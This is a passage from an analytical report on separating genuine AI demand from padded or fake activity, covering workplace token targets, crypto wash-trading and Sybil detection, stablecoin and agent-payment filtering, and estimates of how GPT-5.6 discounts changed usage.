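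Estimates of the cost vary widely. Gergely calculates $900 million at Anthropic's API prices, or about $15 per million tokens, and suspects that Meta paid over $100 million after discounts. But agents mostly reread cached text, which is much cheaper. The coding agent in the earlier example used 1.185 million tokens for $1.35. At that average price, Meta's tokens would cost about $69 million. One of the ranking's titles was "Cache Wizard", which suggests that the ranking tracked cached text, though the reports don't explain how.

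Nobody has published an estimate of how much of this use was padding. Engineers told Gergely that agents used huge numbers of tokens for little result, and that colleagues could tell from the prompts that some of the work at the top of the ranking was throwaway. One long-serving engineer suspected that Meta wanted the extra activity as training data for its own coding model. These are the impressions of a few anonymous employees, and the 60.2 trillion tokens also include those Meta's staff used for ordinary work.

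The ranking disappeared two days after Mann's first article, because its data had leaked, according to its closing message. Meta told Munis that the employee had taken it down without being asked. But Meta had given staff other reasons to use AI. Its head of personnel had told them that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and the company had introduced bonuses of 200% or more for its highest performers.

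### Targets at Microsoft, Salesforce and Amazon

Some employees pad their AI usage only to avoid looking bad. Microsoft has had an internal token ranking since January 2026. A recently hired engineer there told Gergely about asking the model questions already answered in the documentation, having it build features they never intended to use, and giving it jobs they could do faster by hand. The engineer was worried about job security and didn't want to appear to use "too little AI".

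Salesforce expected its engineers to spend at least $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, another coding tool. A desktop widget showed them their spending against these minimums, and a website showed what colleagues had spent. According to Gergely's source there, many developers looked up their teammates' figures and aimed slightly above the average. This can raise usage without any change in the work. If everyone spends 5% above the previous month's average, spending rises by about 80% in a year.

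A group of Amazon employees created KiroRank, a ranking that scored activity on the company's Kiro coding platform. Some staff set agents to work on pointless tasks to raise their scores, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Amazon closed the ranking on 29 May and told Fortune (2026) that it had been a test version used by only some employees. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI".

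Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that Amazon had told employees their token use would not affect performance reviews, but several feared that managers were watching it anyway. Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating*, citing the technology site 404 Media, reports that one employee inflated their use after being told in a performance review that they used AI too little. An informal ranking can therefore work as a target if employees believe that their jobs depend on it.

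The form of the target determines which metric it distorts. A ranking by tokens used rewards volume, so it mainly inflates token counts. A target for the share of staff who use AI each week can be met with one trivial request per person, so it mainly inflates the number of active users.

### Why a payment test misses workplace targets

The other incentives in the table make the product cheaper for the user, so an analyst can look for a discount, a credit or a missing payment. A workplace target involves none of these. The employer pays the normal business price, and the provider may profit on every token. The subsidy rate can therefore be zero when measured against list price and negative when measured against serving cost, even though the extra activity would stop as soon as the target ended.

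Payment is good evidence of value when the person choosing the product also pays for it. In a workplace with a token target, the employee decides what to send to the model and receives any reward, while the employer pays. Even if the employer judged that encouraging AI use was worthwhile overall, it did not judge the value of each request.

Suppose a company with 100 engineers sets a minimum AI spend of $170 a month per engineer, the same as Salesforce's. Without the target, sixty engineers would spend $200 each and forty would spend $50 each. With it, those forty pad their use to reach $170. The provider receives $18,800 a month instead of $14,000, so about a quarter of its revenue from this customer is incentive-driven. The provider sees 100 active users, no discounts and an account that pays every month.

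Weighting use by spending doesn't remove padding and may increase its share. Ankit Jain, a software founder quoted in LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn't last long* (2026), has seen engineers choose the expensive reasoning setting for trivial tasks. Salesforce set its target in dollars, so its engineers could meet it faster by choosing a costlier model.

The employer has the best chance of detecting incentive-driven activity, because it can compare spending with finished work and read a sample of the prompts. But Manu Narayan, chief information officer at the software company GitLab, told LeadDev that it is "really hard to know if somebody's gaming the system". For example, a long prompt may be padded or may be as long as the task requires. A forecaster who sees only the provider's revenue has much less evidence.

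### Budgets, caps and the size of the problem

Several large employers began limiting AI spending within weeks of promoting it. Meta told about 6,000 staff in June that it would limit token use (Mann, 2026, *Tokenminimizing*). According to The Decoder's *Meta shifts from tokenmaxxing to token managing*, Meta projected in its memo that internal use would cost billions of dollars in 2026, and it planned to introduce budgets from 2027. Microsoft introduced limits for its engineers in August (Moore, 2026, *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'*).

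Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in the first four months of the year, spending at three times the planned rate. It then capped each employee at $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). An employee using two tools could therefore spend $3,000, though news reports often give $1,500 as the limit for all tools together.

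Uber's overspending may have resulted from poor budgeting rather than tokenmaxxing, though commentators often treat it as an example of the latter. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, points out that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. The $1,500 cap would also affect only unusually heavy users, since Anthropic's documentation, as reported by Huang and colleagues, puts average Claude Code spending at $150 to $250 per developer a month.

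Uber's chief technology officer has since said that maximising tokens raised costs without necessarily improving productivity. But the company hasn't shown how much of the overspending came from padding and how much from useful work that nobody had budgeted for.

Huang and colleagues argue that the episode has been overstated. They blame poor incentives and weak oversight at a few companies, and did not find the same problems elsewhere. They estimate that even Meta provides only 3–5% of Anthropic's revenue. If half of Meta's use had been padding, removing it would have cost Anthropic 1.5–2.5% of its revenue. Their findings suggest that tokenmaxxing is a small part of AI spending, but they spoke to many of the companies at an industry conference, where keen adopters are likely to be overrepresented. SemiAnalysis also sells forecasts of AI spending to investors.

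One forecast in June was that OpenAI's and Anthropic's API businesses would keep growing at their current pace for the foreseeable future. OpenAI's total revenue, which includes consumer subscriptions as well as API sales, stalled that autumn. By contrast, O'Brien (2026) reports for the Associated Press in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* that tokenmaxxing boosted revenue at both companies, but does not estimate by how much.

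A survey of 591 engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, suggests that token metrics extend well beyond a few companies. In the survey, 58% said their organisation measures AI's impact by token usage, while 57% called such metrics ineffective and 19% called them effective. The final version of LeadDev's *The AI Impact Report 2026* (2026) puts the share calling them ineffective at 58%. If these percentages cover the same respondents, at least 15% work somewhere that uses a measure they consider ineffective. Since 31% said their organisation measures productivity gains, at least 27% work somewhere that tracks tokens but not those gains.

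But an organisation can track tokens without rewarding their use. A finance department needs to count tokens to check its bill, and the survey doesn't show how many of these organisations set targets or rank their staff. The 58% is therefore an upper limit on how common token targets were in this sample, and it doesn't measure how much activity they caused.

The fall in token use after a company drops its ranking is an unreliable measure of padding if the company also imposes a cap at about the same time, because the cap blocks genuine use too. When one aerospace manufacturer introduced a limit of $250 a month, some heavy users reached it in four days, according to Huang and colleagues. Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, opposes rationing partly because it prevents useful work, and argues that a company can recover from overspending in the next quarter but not from being left behind.

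### Whether targets teach people to use AI

Some managers defend targets as a way to get people past their initial reluctance. DORA, a research programme on software teams, found that about 30% of developers trust AI output only a little or not at all. Writing on DORA's behalf, Conaway (2026) explains in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* that a ranking can encourage such people to experiment and can identify skilled users who could teach their colleagues. Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, similarly told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. But Luria considered Amazon's ranking unhealthy, because people will naturally use more of something if they expect a reward for it.

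Conaway concludes that the harms largely outweigh the benefits. Besides the wasted money, DORA has heard of developers hiding their best prompts from colleagues to stay ahead. Conaway also warns that people rewarded for volume may accept poor code without reviewing it properly.

The experience of Shopify, an e-commerce company, gives some support to the learning argument. The company built a token ranking in 2025, when many developers were still trying AI tools for the first time. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Gergely that he talked to the heaviest users about what they were building, which would have made padding their usage embarrassing. Shopify later renamed the ranking a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition and added automatic cut-offs for sudden spikes in spending. Gergely thinks the approach worked, but Shopify has not shown what its developers would have done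 without it.

Better evidence would come from following reluctant employees after a target ends and comparing them with similar colleagues who never had one. Suppose developers use AI twice a week before a target, 20 times a week under it, and settle at 8 after it ends, so that 12 of the 20 weekly uses were temporary. Over the same period, similar developers without a target go from 2 to 5. The target would then explain 3 of the 8 remaining weekly uses, because the other 5 would probably have happened anyway.

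A lasting increase in use would show that the target had led people to form a habit. To show that they had also learned to use the tool well, a company would need evidence that they completed more work of the same quality or used fewer tokens for each accepted piece of work. It should also check how often colleagues have to rewrite the results. Neither Meta nor Amazon appears to have published such a comparison.

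The available data on output can't settle the matter. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, reports in its *AI assisted engineering Q1 impact report* that daily AI users have a median of 2.4 merged pull requests (accepted changes to a program) a week. But productive developers may be more inclined to use AI every day, and output also rose among those who don't use AI at all. DX found that merged pull requests rose only 10–15% from November 2024 to February 2026, far less than the growth in tokens.

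Flat output doesn't prove that a target has failed, either. In a Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 12,000 frontline employees, reported by Rogelberg, 42% said regular AI use saved them about a working day each week. Half of respondents said they were not putting the time saved into other strategic projects. People could therefore learn to work faster without their employer getting more finished work.

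### A simulation of padded use

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, simulated what happens when people treat token use as a goal. No human workers took part. One language model played an employee who supervised a second model, the agent, on tasks with checkable answers. Under "token-max" instructions, the simulated employee kept asking for more work. Under "outcome-max" instructions, it aimed for a correct result at the lowest cost. The main software test consisted of repairing faults in existing programs:

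| Result | Token-max | Outcome-max |
|---|---|---|
| Faults repaired, all tasks | 48.8% | 48.2% |
| Faults repaired, hard tasks | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Average tokens per task | 21,100 | 9,400 |

Overall, token-max used more than twice as many tokens for almost the same number of repairs, but the extra checking was useful on hard tasks. In one pair of runs, the agent's first repair failed both times. The token-max employee asked whether the change would break existing code, which led to a successful repair, while the outcome-max employee accepted the faulty version.

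The simulation gives an idea of what padding costs if people behave this way, but it can't show that a token target would make them do so, because Xu and colleagues told the simulated employees how to behave. They found no reliable difference in efficiency when they gave the employees only the goal, without rules about when to continue. The accounts from Microsoft and Salesforce are better evidence that targets change behaviour, though they come from a handful of engineers.

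The paper recommends judging AI use by verified results per dollar. If Y is the number of tasks solved so far and C is their cost, further spending ΔC that solves ΔY more tasks improves this score only when:

ΔY/ΔC > Y/C

This rule can stop useful work too early. Suppose an employee has solved ten tasks for $20 and could solve an eleventh for another $4. Solving it would lower the score from 0.5 to 0.46 tasks per dollar, so an employee following the rule would stop. If the company values each solution at $100, stopping would cost it $96. An employer that replaced a token ranking with this score might get rid of the padding but also discourage work on its hardest problems. Similarly, an analyst who treats every long, expensive session as tokenmaxxing would remove some of the most valuable use from the count.

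## Removing fake and duplicate activity

The engineers who padded their usage at Microsoft and Salesforce were real employees, but some activity has no separate user behind it. A crypto exchange can inflate its volume by trading with itself, which is called wash trading, and one person can open hundreds of accounts that pose as separate customers, known as Sybil accounts. Many of the published methods for finding such activity come from crypto markets, where researchers can download millions of trades and transfers. Methods that group accounts by owner carry over well to AI services, but those that look for signs of automation mostly don't, because many genuine users of AI models are programs.

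### Three tests for wash trading

Crypto exchanges have a strong reason to fake trading volume. In 2019 the website CoinMarketCap ranked them almost exactly by the volume they reported. In *Crypto Wash Trading*, Cong, Li and colleagues (2021) estimate that an exchange could climb more than 25 places if 70% of its volume was fake. They analysed 448 million trades in four cryptocurrencies on 29 exchanges between July and November 2019. Their benchmark was the three exchanges licensed by New York State's financial regulator. They used web traffic to divide the other 26, which were unregulated, into 10 better-known and 16 lesser-known exchanges.

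The first test looks at the leading digit of each trade's size. In many natural sets of numbers, low leading digits are more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the share of numbers that begin with the digit d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30.1% of numbers should begin with 1 and only 4.6% with 9. The law suits trade sizes because traders' budgets grow and shrink by percentages. A budget that grows 10% a month takes about seven months to go from 1 bitcoin to 2, but only about one month to go from 9 to 10. A program that picks trade sizes at random from a fixed range won't reproduce this pattern. All three licensed exchanges passed a test of whether their trade sizes followed the law. Two of the 10 better-known unregulated exchanges and eight of the 16 lesser-known ones failed it in at least one currency.

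The second test relies on people's tendency to choose round numbers. On one licensed exchange, trades of exactly 0.02 bitcoin made up 16.4% of all trades between 0.015 and 0.025 bitcoin, while the most common unrounded size made up 2.5%. Half of the lesser-known exchanges showed no clustering at round sizes in any currency.

The third test covers the largest 10% of trades. In established financial markets, the share of trades larger than x falls roughly in proportion to x^(−α), with α between 1 and 2. If α is 1.5, trades above 1 bitcoin are about 32 times as common as trades above 10 bitcoins. The licensed exchanges fitted this pattern, but three-quarters of the lesser-known ones did not.

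These tests can identify suspicious trading on an exchange, but they can't measure how much of it is fake. To estimate that, Cong and colleagues measured how much unrounded volume normally accompanies a given amount of round volume on the licensed exchanges, and treated any unrounded volume above that level on other exchanges as wash trading. About 30% of trades on the licensed exchanges were round. In a simplified version of the method, an exchange with 30 round trades should have about 70 unrounded ones. If it reports 270, 200 of its 300 trades count as fake. The full method estimated that 77.5% of volume on the unregulated exchanges was fake, with averages of 53.4% for the better-known group and about 82% for the rest.

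That estimate assumes that honest trading programs are equally common on both kinds of exchange, and the results for Binance, Huobi and OKEx give some reason to doubt this. All three passed the leading-digit test in every currency and failed only one or two tests overall, yet the method classed more than half of their volume, on average, as fake. Either their wash traders imitated real trade sizes well or the method misclassified honest automated trading as fake. A more cautious calculation, based only on leading digits, put the fake share at 16.3%. Cong and colleagues regard this as a lower bound because it misses fake trades that happen to follow Benford's law. They also expect wash traders to adapt now that the tests are public.

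The tests would work badly on AI logs. The second test would have nothing to measure, because people don't pick round numbers of tokens for their requests. The leading-digit test could mistake genuine use for fake activity. If an application added 2,000 tokens of instructions to every short question, nearly all of its token totals would begin with 2, even if every question came from a real customer.

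### Grouping accounts by owner

A crypto project that pays an airdrop to every qualifying account will pay a person with 500 of them 500 times. Such a person usually leaves traces. New accounts need money for transaction fees, and one wallet often funds them all, sometimes in identical amounts. A script may open the accounts within minutes of each other and repeat the same actions in the same order on each one.

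Hop Protocol, a service for moving crypto assets between blockchains, gave researchers data on its airdrop. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022) describes how they grouped accounts with similar sets of activities, then looked for regular patterns of transfers within each group.

The second step matters because judging by similar behaviour alone would flag honest users. Two strangers who follow the same online guide to qualifying for an airdrop will take the same steps in the same order. Shared funding can also mislead, since everyone who withdraws money from the same exchange appears to have the same funder. Honest users who are wrongly flagged lose the payout. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) describes an earlier method that reduced such mistakes by examining the users in each suspicious group and removing from the group those who didn't fit. However, somebody had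 to study each airdrop separately and adjust the settings by hand.

An AI company can group accounts in much the same way, using payment cards, phone numbers, devices and network addresses. It will also get the same kind of false positives, because thousands of students may share one university's network address, just as thousands of strangers share an exchange's wallet.

### Filtering stablecoin transfers

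A stablecoin is a crypto token that its issuer tries to keep at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. People often cite the total value of stablecoin transfers as evidence that businesses and consumers are adopting them for payments, but bots and exchanges make many of the transfers. The payments company Visa therefore publishes the total both before and after filtering. Its current filter has three main rules:

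1. Count only the largest transfer within each transaction. If a trader's $1,000 passes through three intermediaries on its way to a seller, the raw total includes four transfers of $1,000 and the filtered total includes one.
2. Exclude known bots, exchange deposits and withdrawals, and the creation or destruction of stablecoins. The filter draws on labels for over 3 million addresses.
3. Exclude any unlabelled address that sends more than 1,000 transactions or $10 million within 30 days.

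Allium's *Making sense of stablecoins*, published by the data firm that worked on the filter, reports that the first version reduced one month's stablecoin transfers in 2024 from $2.65 trillion to $265 billion, or 10% of the original. Visa's *Stablecoins and the future of onchain finance* (2025) reports a fall from $33 trillion to $6.4 trillion over twelve months, leaving 19%. Rolfe's *The Stablecoin Volume Illusion* quotes figures for a more recent 30-day period, in which $1.1 trillion of $4.6 trillion remained, or 24%.

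The filtering rules have changed, so the rising share doesn't prove that stablecoin use has become more genuine. Exchange deposits and withdrawals made up 36% of filtered volume in 2025, and the current filter excludes them. To measure growth, an analyst would have to apply the same rules to every year.

Even after filtering, the total includes a lot of trading. In *Stablecoin Payments*, a Boston Consulting Group white paper, Batra, Zevin and colleagues (2026) started with $62 trillion of transfers in 2025. They removed about $50 trillion of bot and internal activity and another $7.5 trillion of intermediate steps, which left $4.2 trillion. From the size, frequency and direction of the remaining transfers, they inferred that $350–550 billion were payments for goods and services, less than 1% of the original total. They left another $950 billion unclassified, about twice as much as they counted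 as payments.

McKinsey's *Stablecoins in payments* gives a similar figure of about $390 billion for 2025, although its total before filtering was only $35 trillion. The agreement is encouraging, but the growth estimates differ widely. Batra and colleagues found that payments between businesses grew by about 65% in a year, while McKinsey found growth of 733%, so a forecaster would get very different growth rates from two careful filters.

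Fixed limits also cause predictable errors. A payroll company that pays 1,500 workers a month from one unlabelled address would exceed Visa's limit, while a bot could make 10,000 transfers and stay under it by spreading them across 11 addresses. The limit would work even less well for AI services. The coding agent in the earlier example made 30 calls per task, so its owner would pass 1,000 calls on the 34th task of the month. Excluding such accounts would remove many ordinary programmers.

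### Payments by AI agents

x402 is a protocol that lets AI agents pay for data and online services. When an agent requests something that costs money, the seller's server replies with a price. The agent signs a stablecoin payment, and a company called a facilitator submits it to a blockchain and covers the transaction fee. Enthusiasts have cited more than a hundred million of these payments as evidence of a new economy run by agents.

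Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce*, examined 280 days of activity on the blockchain Base, ending in June 2026. Their first difficulty was that blockchains don't mark payments as x402. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted* (2026), a study of another agent system, gives an upper bound by counting every stablecoin payment that uses the same technical format as x402. Ling and colleagues counted only payments submitted by a known facilitator. This reduced the count by just 2.5%, to 136.7 million, but cut the total value by 94%, from $772 million to $44.1 million.

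The usual signs of fakery were little help. A genuine agent may pay the same tiny amount thousands of times a day, exactly as a wash-trading bot would. Common funding proves little either, because a company that manages wallets for its customers' agents may fill them all from one account. Ling and colleagues therefore asked whether the money reached anyone outside the group of wallets that had supplied it. They sorted the payments into three categories:

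| What the money did | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Returned to the same wallet or stayed in a completely closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Moved between linked wallets in a group that was not completely closed | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Reached a wallet outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Most of the first category came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025, then stopped within two seconds of each other. In one group in the second category, a single funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which sent 98% of the money back to the funder.

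The first two categories together make up 85% of x402 payments, but only the first is proven to be fake. Some linked wallets may belong to a platform that is settling its own accounts on behalf of real customers. Those payments may reflect real demand, but they still can't be counted as millions of independent purchases. At most $20.3 million of the $44.1 million was genuine, and only about $188,000 demonstrably reached an advertised service outside the payer's group. This hundredfold range can't be narrowed using public records because they don't include whether a seller delivered anything.

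Inflating the count cost the operators almost nothing. Facilitators paid an estimated $356,000 in blockchain fees for all 136.7 million payments, about a quarter of a cent each. When the largest facilitator began charging for its service on 1 January 2026, payments fell sharply. Several large groups of wallets were also shutting down that month, so Ling and colleagues do not attribute the whole fall to the fee.

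Splitting total payments into the number of paying wallets and the payments per wallet would have raised suspicion earlier. Between October and December 2025, the number of paying wallets fell by 73%, from about 175,000 to 47,000, while payments per wallet rose from 23 to 920. Heavier genuine use by agents could produce the same pattern, so it justifies an investigation but does not prove that the activity was fake.

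Timing was also a partial clue. Wallets that paid advertised services tended to be busier at certain hours, presumably because people were directing the agents. The wallets in closed groups paid at nearly the same rate around the clock. An AI company could look for this daily pattern in its own logs, but it would have to allow for legitimate jobs that run overnight.

### Paid app installs

Some activity comes from real people who have no interest in the product. For *Understanding Incentivized Mobile App Installs on Google Play Store*, Farooqi, Feal and colleagues (2020) published a voice memo app and ordered 500 installs from each of three companies that pay people to install apps. They received 1,679 installs, and the app's public install count on Google Play rose from zero to over 1,000. Only seven people pressed the record button, the app's single function, on the day after installing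 it.

A few of the installs showed signs of fraud. Twenty came from different phones in the same small block of network addresses, and 18 of those phones shared a wireless network and had been modified to remove the manufacturer's restrictions. Four others came from software imitating a phone. But most of the installs seem to have come from people earning small sums. Depending on the company, between 42% and 98% of users had another app on their phone with a word such as "money" or "cash" in its name. A filter for bots and duplicate accounts would let nearly all of these people through.

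Checking whether users do anything after installing would catch them, but developers can buy that too. Farooqi and colleagues collected 2,126 offers for 922 apps over three months in 2019:

| What the user had to do | Share of offers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Install and open the app | 47% | $0.06 |
| Register an account | 11% | $0.34 |
| Use the app in some other way, such as reaching a level in a game | 37% | $0.50 |
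| Make a purchase | 5% | $2.98 |

At these rates, a developer could obtain 100,000 registered users for $34,000 in rewards. The last row is more troubling for analysts because even a paying customer may have received a reward for buying.

Install counts also rose for 12% of the apps in these campaigns on platforms that vetted developers and 16% on those that didn't, compared with 2% of 300 other apps over a similar period. Developers who buy installs may also advertise in other ways, so the campaigns may not have caused the whole difference. Google's rules forbid using paid installs to manipulate an app's position in its store, but the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a separate study, blames lax enforcement for the continued presence of apps that offer rewards for installs.

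### Repeated free trials and resold access

Free trials are the most obvious source of duplicate accounts at AI companies. A person who uses up one trial can register again with a new email address, and the company then pays for more computing. *AI companies must watch out for freeloaders burning tokens for free* (Singh, 2026) cites research by the payments company Stripe that links more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies to multi-account abuse. Singh is an executive at Stripe, which sells tools for detecting this kind of fraud and so benefits if its customers believe the problem is large.

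Even if the figure is right, fake accounts probably make up less than a sixth of weekly users, because people who open accounts for the free credits tend to abandon them once the credits run out. When several accounts are linked to one person, an analyst should count them as one user. Suppose 170 of 1,000 sign-ups belong to people who opened five accounts each. Those accounts represent 34 users, so the correct total is 864. Deleting all 170 would give 830, which leaves those 34 people out.

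Charging by use reduces duplicate accounts only if the free allowance is small. Singh gives the example of Lovable, a service that builds software from written instructions, which moved from subscriptions to charging for tokens. Its customers still get a free allowance, so people who don't want to pay still have a reason to open new accounts.

Resold access can distort a user count in either direction. An AI company counts one user if a reseller shares a single subscription among 20 customers, but 100 users if the reseller spreads those customers' requests across 100 free trials. Deleting the trial accounts would remove the inflation, but also the 20 people who wanted to use the model. They may not be willing to pay the normal price, so it is unclear how much of their use is genuine. Visa warns of a similar problem with stablecoins, where one address can serve several people.

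An AI company has better evidence for identifying fake and duplicate activity than a crypto researcher does. It can see payment details, devices and prompts, whereas a blockchain records little more than addresses, amounts and times. But anyone can inspect the blockchain, while outsiders normally see none of the AI company's records and so could not repeat the x402 study on ChatGPT or Gemini. They have to rely on the company's own filter, and few companies explain what theirs removes.

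### How a filter's errors change a user count

Every filter misses some fake accounts and removes some genuine ones. Let x be the share of accounts that are fake, s the share of fake accounts that the filter catches, and f the share of genuine accounts that it removes by mistake. Then:

share removed = s·x + f·(1 − x)

Take a service with 10 million accounts and a filter that catches 80% of fakes but also removes 5% of genuine accounts. The result depends heavily on how many fakes there are to begin with:

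| Fake share | Genuine accounts | Accounts removed | Genuine accounts removed by mistake | Filtered count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 million | 875,000 | 475,000 | 9.125 million | −4% |
| 20% | 8 million | 2 million | 400,000 | 8 million | None |
| 40% | 6 million | 3.5 million | 300,000 | 6.5 million | +8% |

In the middle row, the filtered count is correct only because the filter misses 400,000 fake accounts and wrongly removes 400,000 genuine ones. In the top row, more than half of the removed accounts are genuine. The filter can also distort trends. If the fake share rose from 5% to 40% while the total stayed at 10 million, the number of genuine accounts would fall by 37%, but the filtered count would fall by only 29%.

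An analyst who knows both error rates can work backwards to the true fake share:

x = (share removed − f) / (s − f)

The formula's result depends heavily on the error rates when it is applied to Stripe's figure of one in six. If Stripe's system catches 80% of abusive sign-ups and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, the true share is about 16%, close to the published figure. If it still catches 80% but wrongly flags 10%, the true share is below 10%. If it wrongly flags 5% but catches only half of the abusive sign-ups, the true share is about 26%. These error rates are invented, but without the real ones an outsider can't tell which estimate is closest.

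An auditor with access to a company's systems could estimate both rates. To estimate s, the auditor could open a few hundred duplicate accounts and count how many the filter catches, though professional abusers may hide their accounts better than an auditor would. To estimate f, the auditor could ask a random sample of account holders to verify their identity, then check how many of the genuine ones the filter had flagged. Outsiders can sometimes run a rough test, as Farooqi and colleagues did by buying installs and watching Google's public count rise. That wouldn't work on ChatGPT's weekly user figure, because a few thousand extra accounts are too few to show up in a number rounded to 1.2 billion.

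Publishing the filter's rules would help outsiders, but it would also help people evade the filter. Visa publishes its rules despite that risk, which lets other analysts compare methods. Batra and colleagues, for example, used the same limits of 1,000 transactions and $10 million. An AI company losing money to free-trial abuse has more reason to keep its limits secret. It could still publish its user count before and after filtering, and error rates that an auditor has checked, without revealing how the filter works.

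## Estimating how much activity a discount caused

After removing fake and duplicate accounts, an analyst still has to work out how much of the remaining activity depends on a low price. The analyst should compare the discounted product with a similar one whose price stayed the same, because AI use has been growing quickly anyway and a simple comparison of use before and during the discount would include that growth.

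### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a company halves the price of model A for three weeks and leaves the price of model B unchanged. The table shows each model's use in billions of tokens a day.

| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (discounted) | 100 | 300 | 240 |
| Model B (not discounted) | 200 | 300 | 320 |

Model A's use tripled during the discount, but model B's grew by half without one. If A would otherwise have kept pace with B, it would have reached 150 billion tokens a day, so the discount doubled its use. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Write T for the discounted product's activity and C for the comparison product's, with 0, 1 and 2 marking the periods before, during and after the discount. Then:

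effect of the discount = ln(T₁/T₀) − ln(C₁/C₀)

In the example this is ln 3 − ln 1.5 = 0.693, and e^0.693 = 2. Using logarithms compares the products' growth rates, which matters when the products differ in size. Using plain token counts would mean assuming that A, which started at half B's size, would have gained the same 100 billion tokens as B without the discount. The estimated effect of the discount would then be 100 billion tokens instead of 150 billion.

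A forecaster also needs to know what happened when the discount ended:

effect of ending it = ln(T₂/T₁) − ln(C₂/C₁)

Model A's use fell by 20% while B's grew by about 7%, so A ended up 25% below where it would have been if it had grown at B's rate. By the definition used here, about a quarter of A's activity during the discount was incentive-driven. The discount had caused half of A's activity in that period, so about half of the activity it caused continued after it ended.

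These calculations depend on two main assumptions. The first is parallel trends, meaning that the two products would have grown at the same rate without the discount. An analyst can't observe this, but can check whether they grew at the same rate in the months before the discount. The second is no spillover, meaning that the discount did not affect the comparison product. If 30 billion of A's tokens came from customers who switched from B because of the discount, then B would have reached 330 billion without it, and the discount raised A's use by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2.

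Customers can also shift work into the discount period. A company with a million old documents to summarise might wait for a discount it knows is coming, then rush to finish before it ends. Use would be unusually low both before and after the discount, so comparing the discount period with either would exaggerate the discount's effect.

### The GPT-5.6 discounts

OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026: Sol (the most capable), Terra (mid-range) and Luna (the cheapest). From 27 July to 14 August, customers who used Terra or Luna through OpenRouter paid half price. On 30 July, OpenAI also cut its list prices by 20% for Terra and about 80% for Luna. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) says such cuts often come months after a launch and mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models. Together, the list-price cuts and the promotion made Terra 60% cheaper and Luna about 90%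 cheaper than at launch for OpenRouter customers.

OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, published on 25 August, compares average daily use during the 19-day promotion with use in the 19 days before it. The comparison model is Sol, whose price did not change and whose use rose only from 71.2 billion to 79.1 billion tokens a day.

These figures give a rough price elasticity, the percentage change in use for each 1% change in price. For large changes, the calculation uses logarithms:

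elasticity = ln(growth relative to the comparison) / ln(new price / old price)

Terra's tokens grew 5.6-fold, or 5.04-fold relative to Sol, so its elasticity was ln 5.04 / ln 0.4, or about −1.8. The same calculation gives −1.1 for Luna. Multiplying each model's token growth by its new price as a share of the old one gives the change in spending:

| Model | Growth in daily tokens | Price cut | Elasticity | Growth in spending |
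|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 5.6-fold | 60% | −1.8 | 2.2-fold |
| Luna | 13.8-fold | 90% | −1.1 | 1.4-fold |
| Sol | 1.1-fold | None | – | 1.1-fold |

Luna's token usage grew almost 14-fold, but its customers spent only about 40% more. The spending column is an estimate because OpenRouter published growth figures for tokens but not for spending.

A discount should increase token use even without the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. OpenRouter presents the surge as an example of the paradox, but *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter condition than a rise in tokens. If competition keeps the price of a token equal to the cost of producing it, total spending equals the value of the resources used, and that total rises after a fall in cost only if the elasticity is more negative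 than −1. Both GPT-5.6 estimates meet this condition, though Luna's only just does.

A promotion is also a poor example of the paradox, because it lowers the price without making the model more efficient. The permanent cuts are better examples, since OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes them to efficiency gains.

### How much the estimates could be wrong

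The biggest problem is that the models were new. The pre-discount period starts on 8 July, a day before their release, so it includes a day with no use and the days when developers were first trying them. Sol launched at the same time, so comparing them with it removes some of the distortion. But developers may try a flagship model immediately and take weeks to test a cheaper one before moving bulk work to it. If so, use of Terra and Luna would have grown faster than use of Sol even at full price.

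A fairly small difference in growth unrelated to the price cuts would change the conclusion about Luna. If Luna's use would have grown 24% more than Sol's without any cut, its elasticity would be −1 and the cuts would not have raised spending. For the same to be true of Terra, its use would have had to double relative to Sol's without a cut.

Sol is also an obvious substitute for Terra, so the discount probably drew some work away from Sol. If Sol's use would otherwise have grown by 25%, the elasticities would be about −1.6 for Terra and −1.0 for Luna. The timing of the price cuts has the opposite effect, because the discount was only 50% for the first three days. Averaging the price over the whole promotion moves Luna's estimate from −1.1 to about −1.2 and barely changes Terra's.

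The spending figures assume that customers kept using the same mix of input, output and cached tokens. OpenRouter now shows customers paying an average of $0.54 to $0.78 per million input tokens on Terra's two busiest routes, against a list price of $2, largely because cached tokens cost only $0.20 per million. Suppose the discount attracted coding agents and the cached share of Terra's input rose from 50% to 85%. The average price per million input tokens would fall from $1.10 to $0.47 before any discount. Spending on Terra's input would then have dropped by about 4% during the promotion, instead of more than doubling.

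### New use or use taken from rivals

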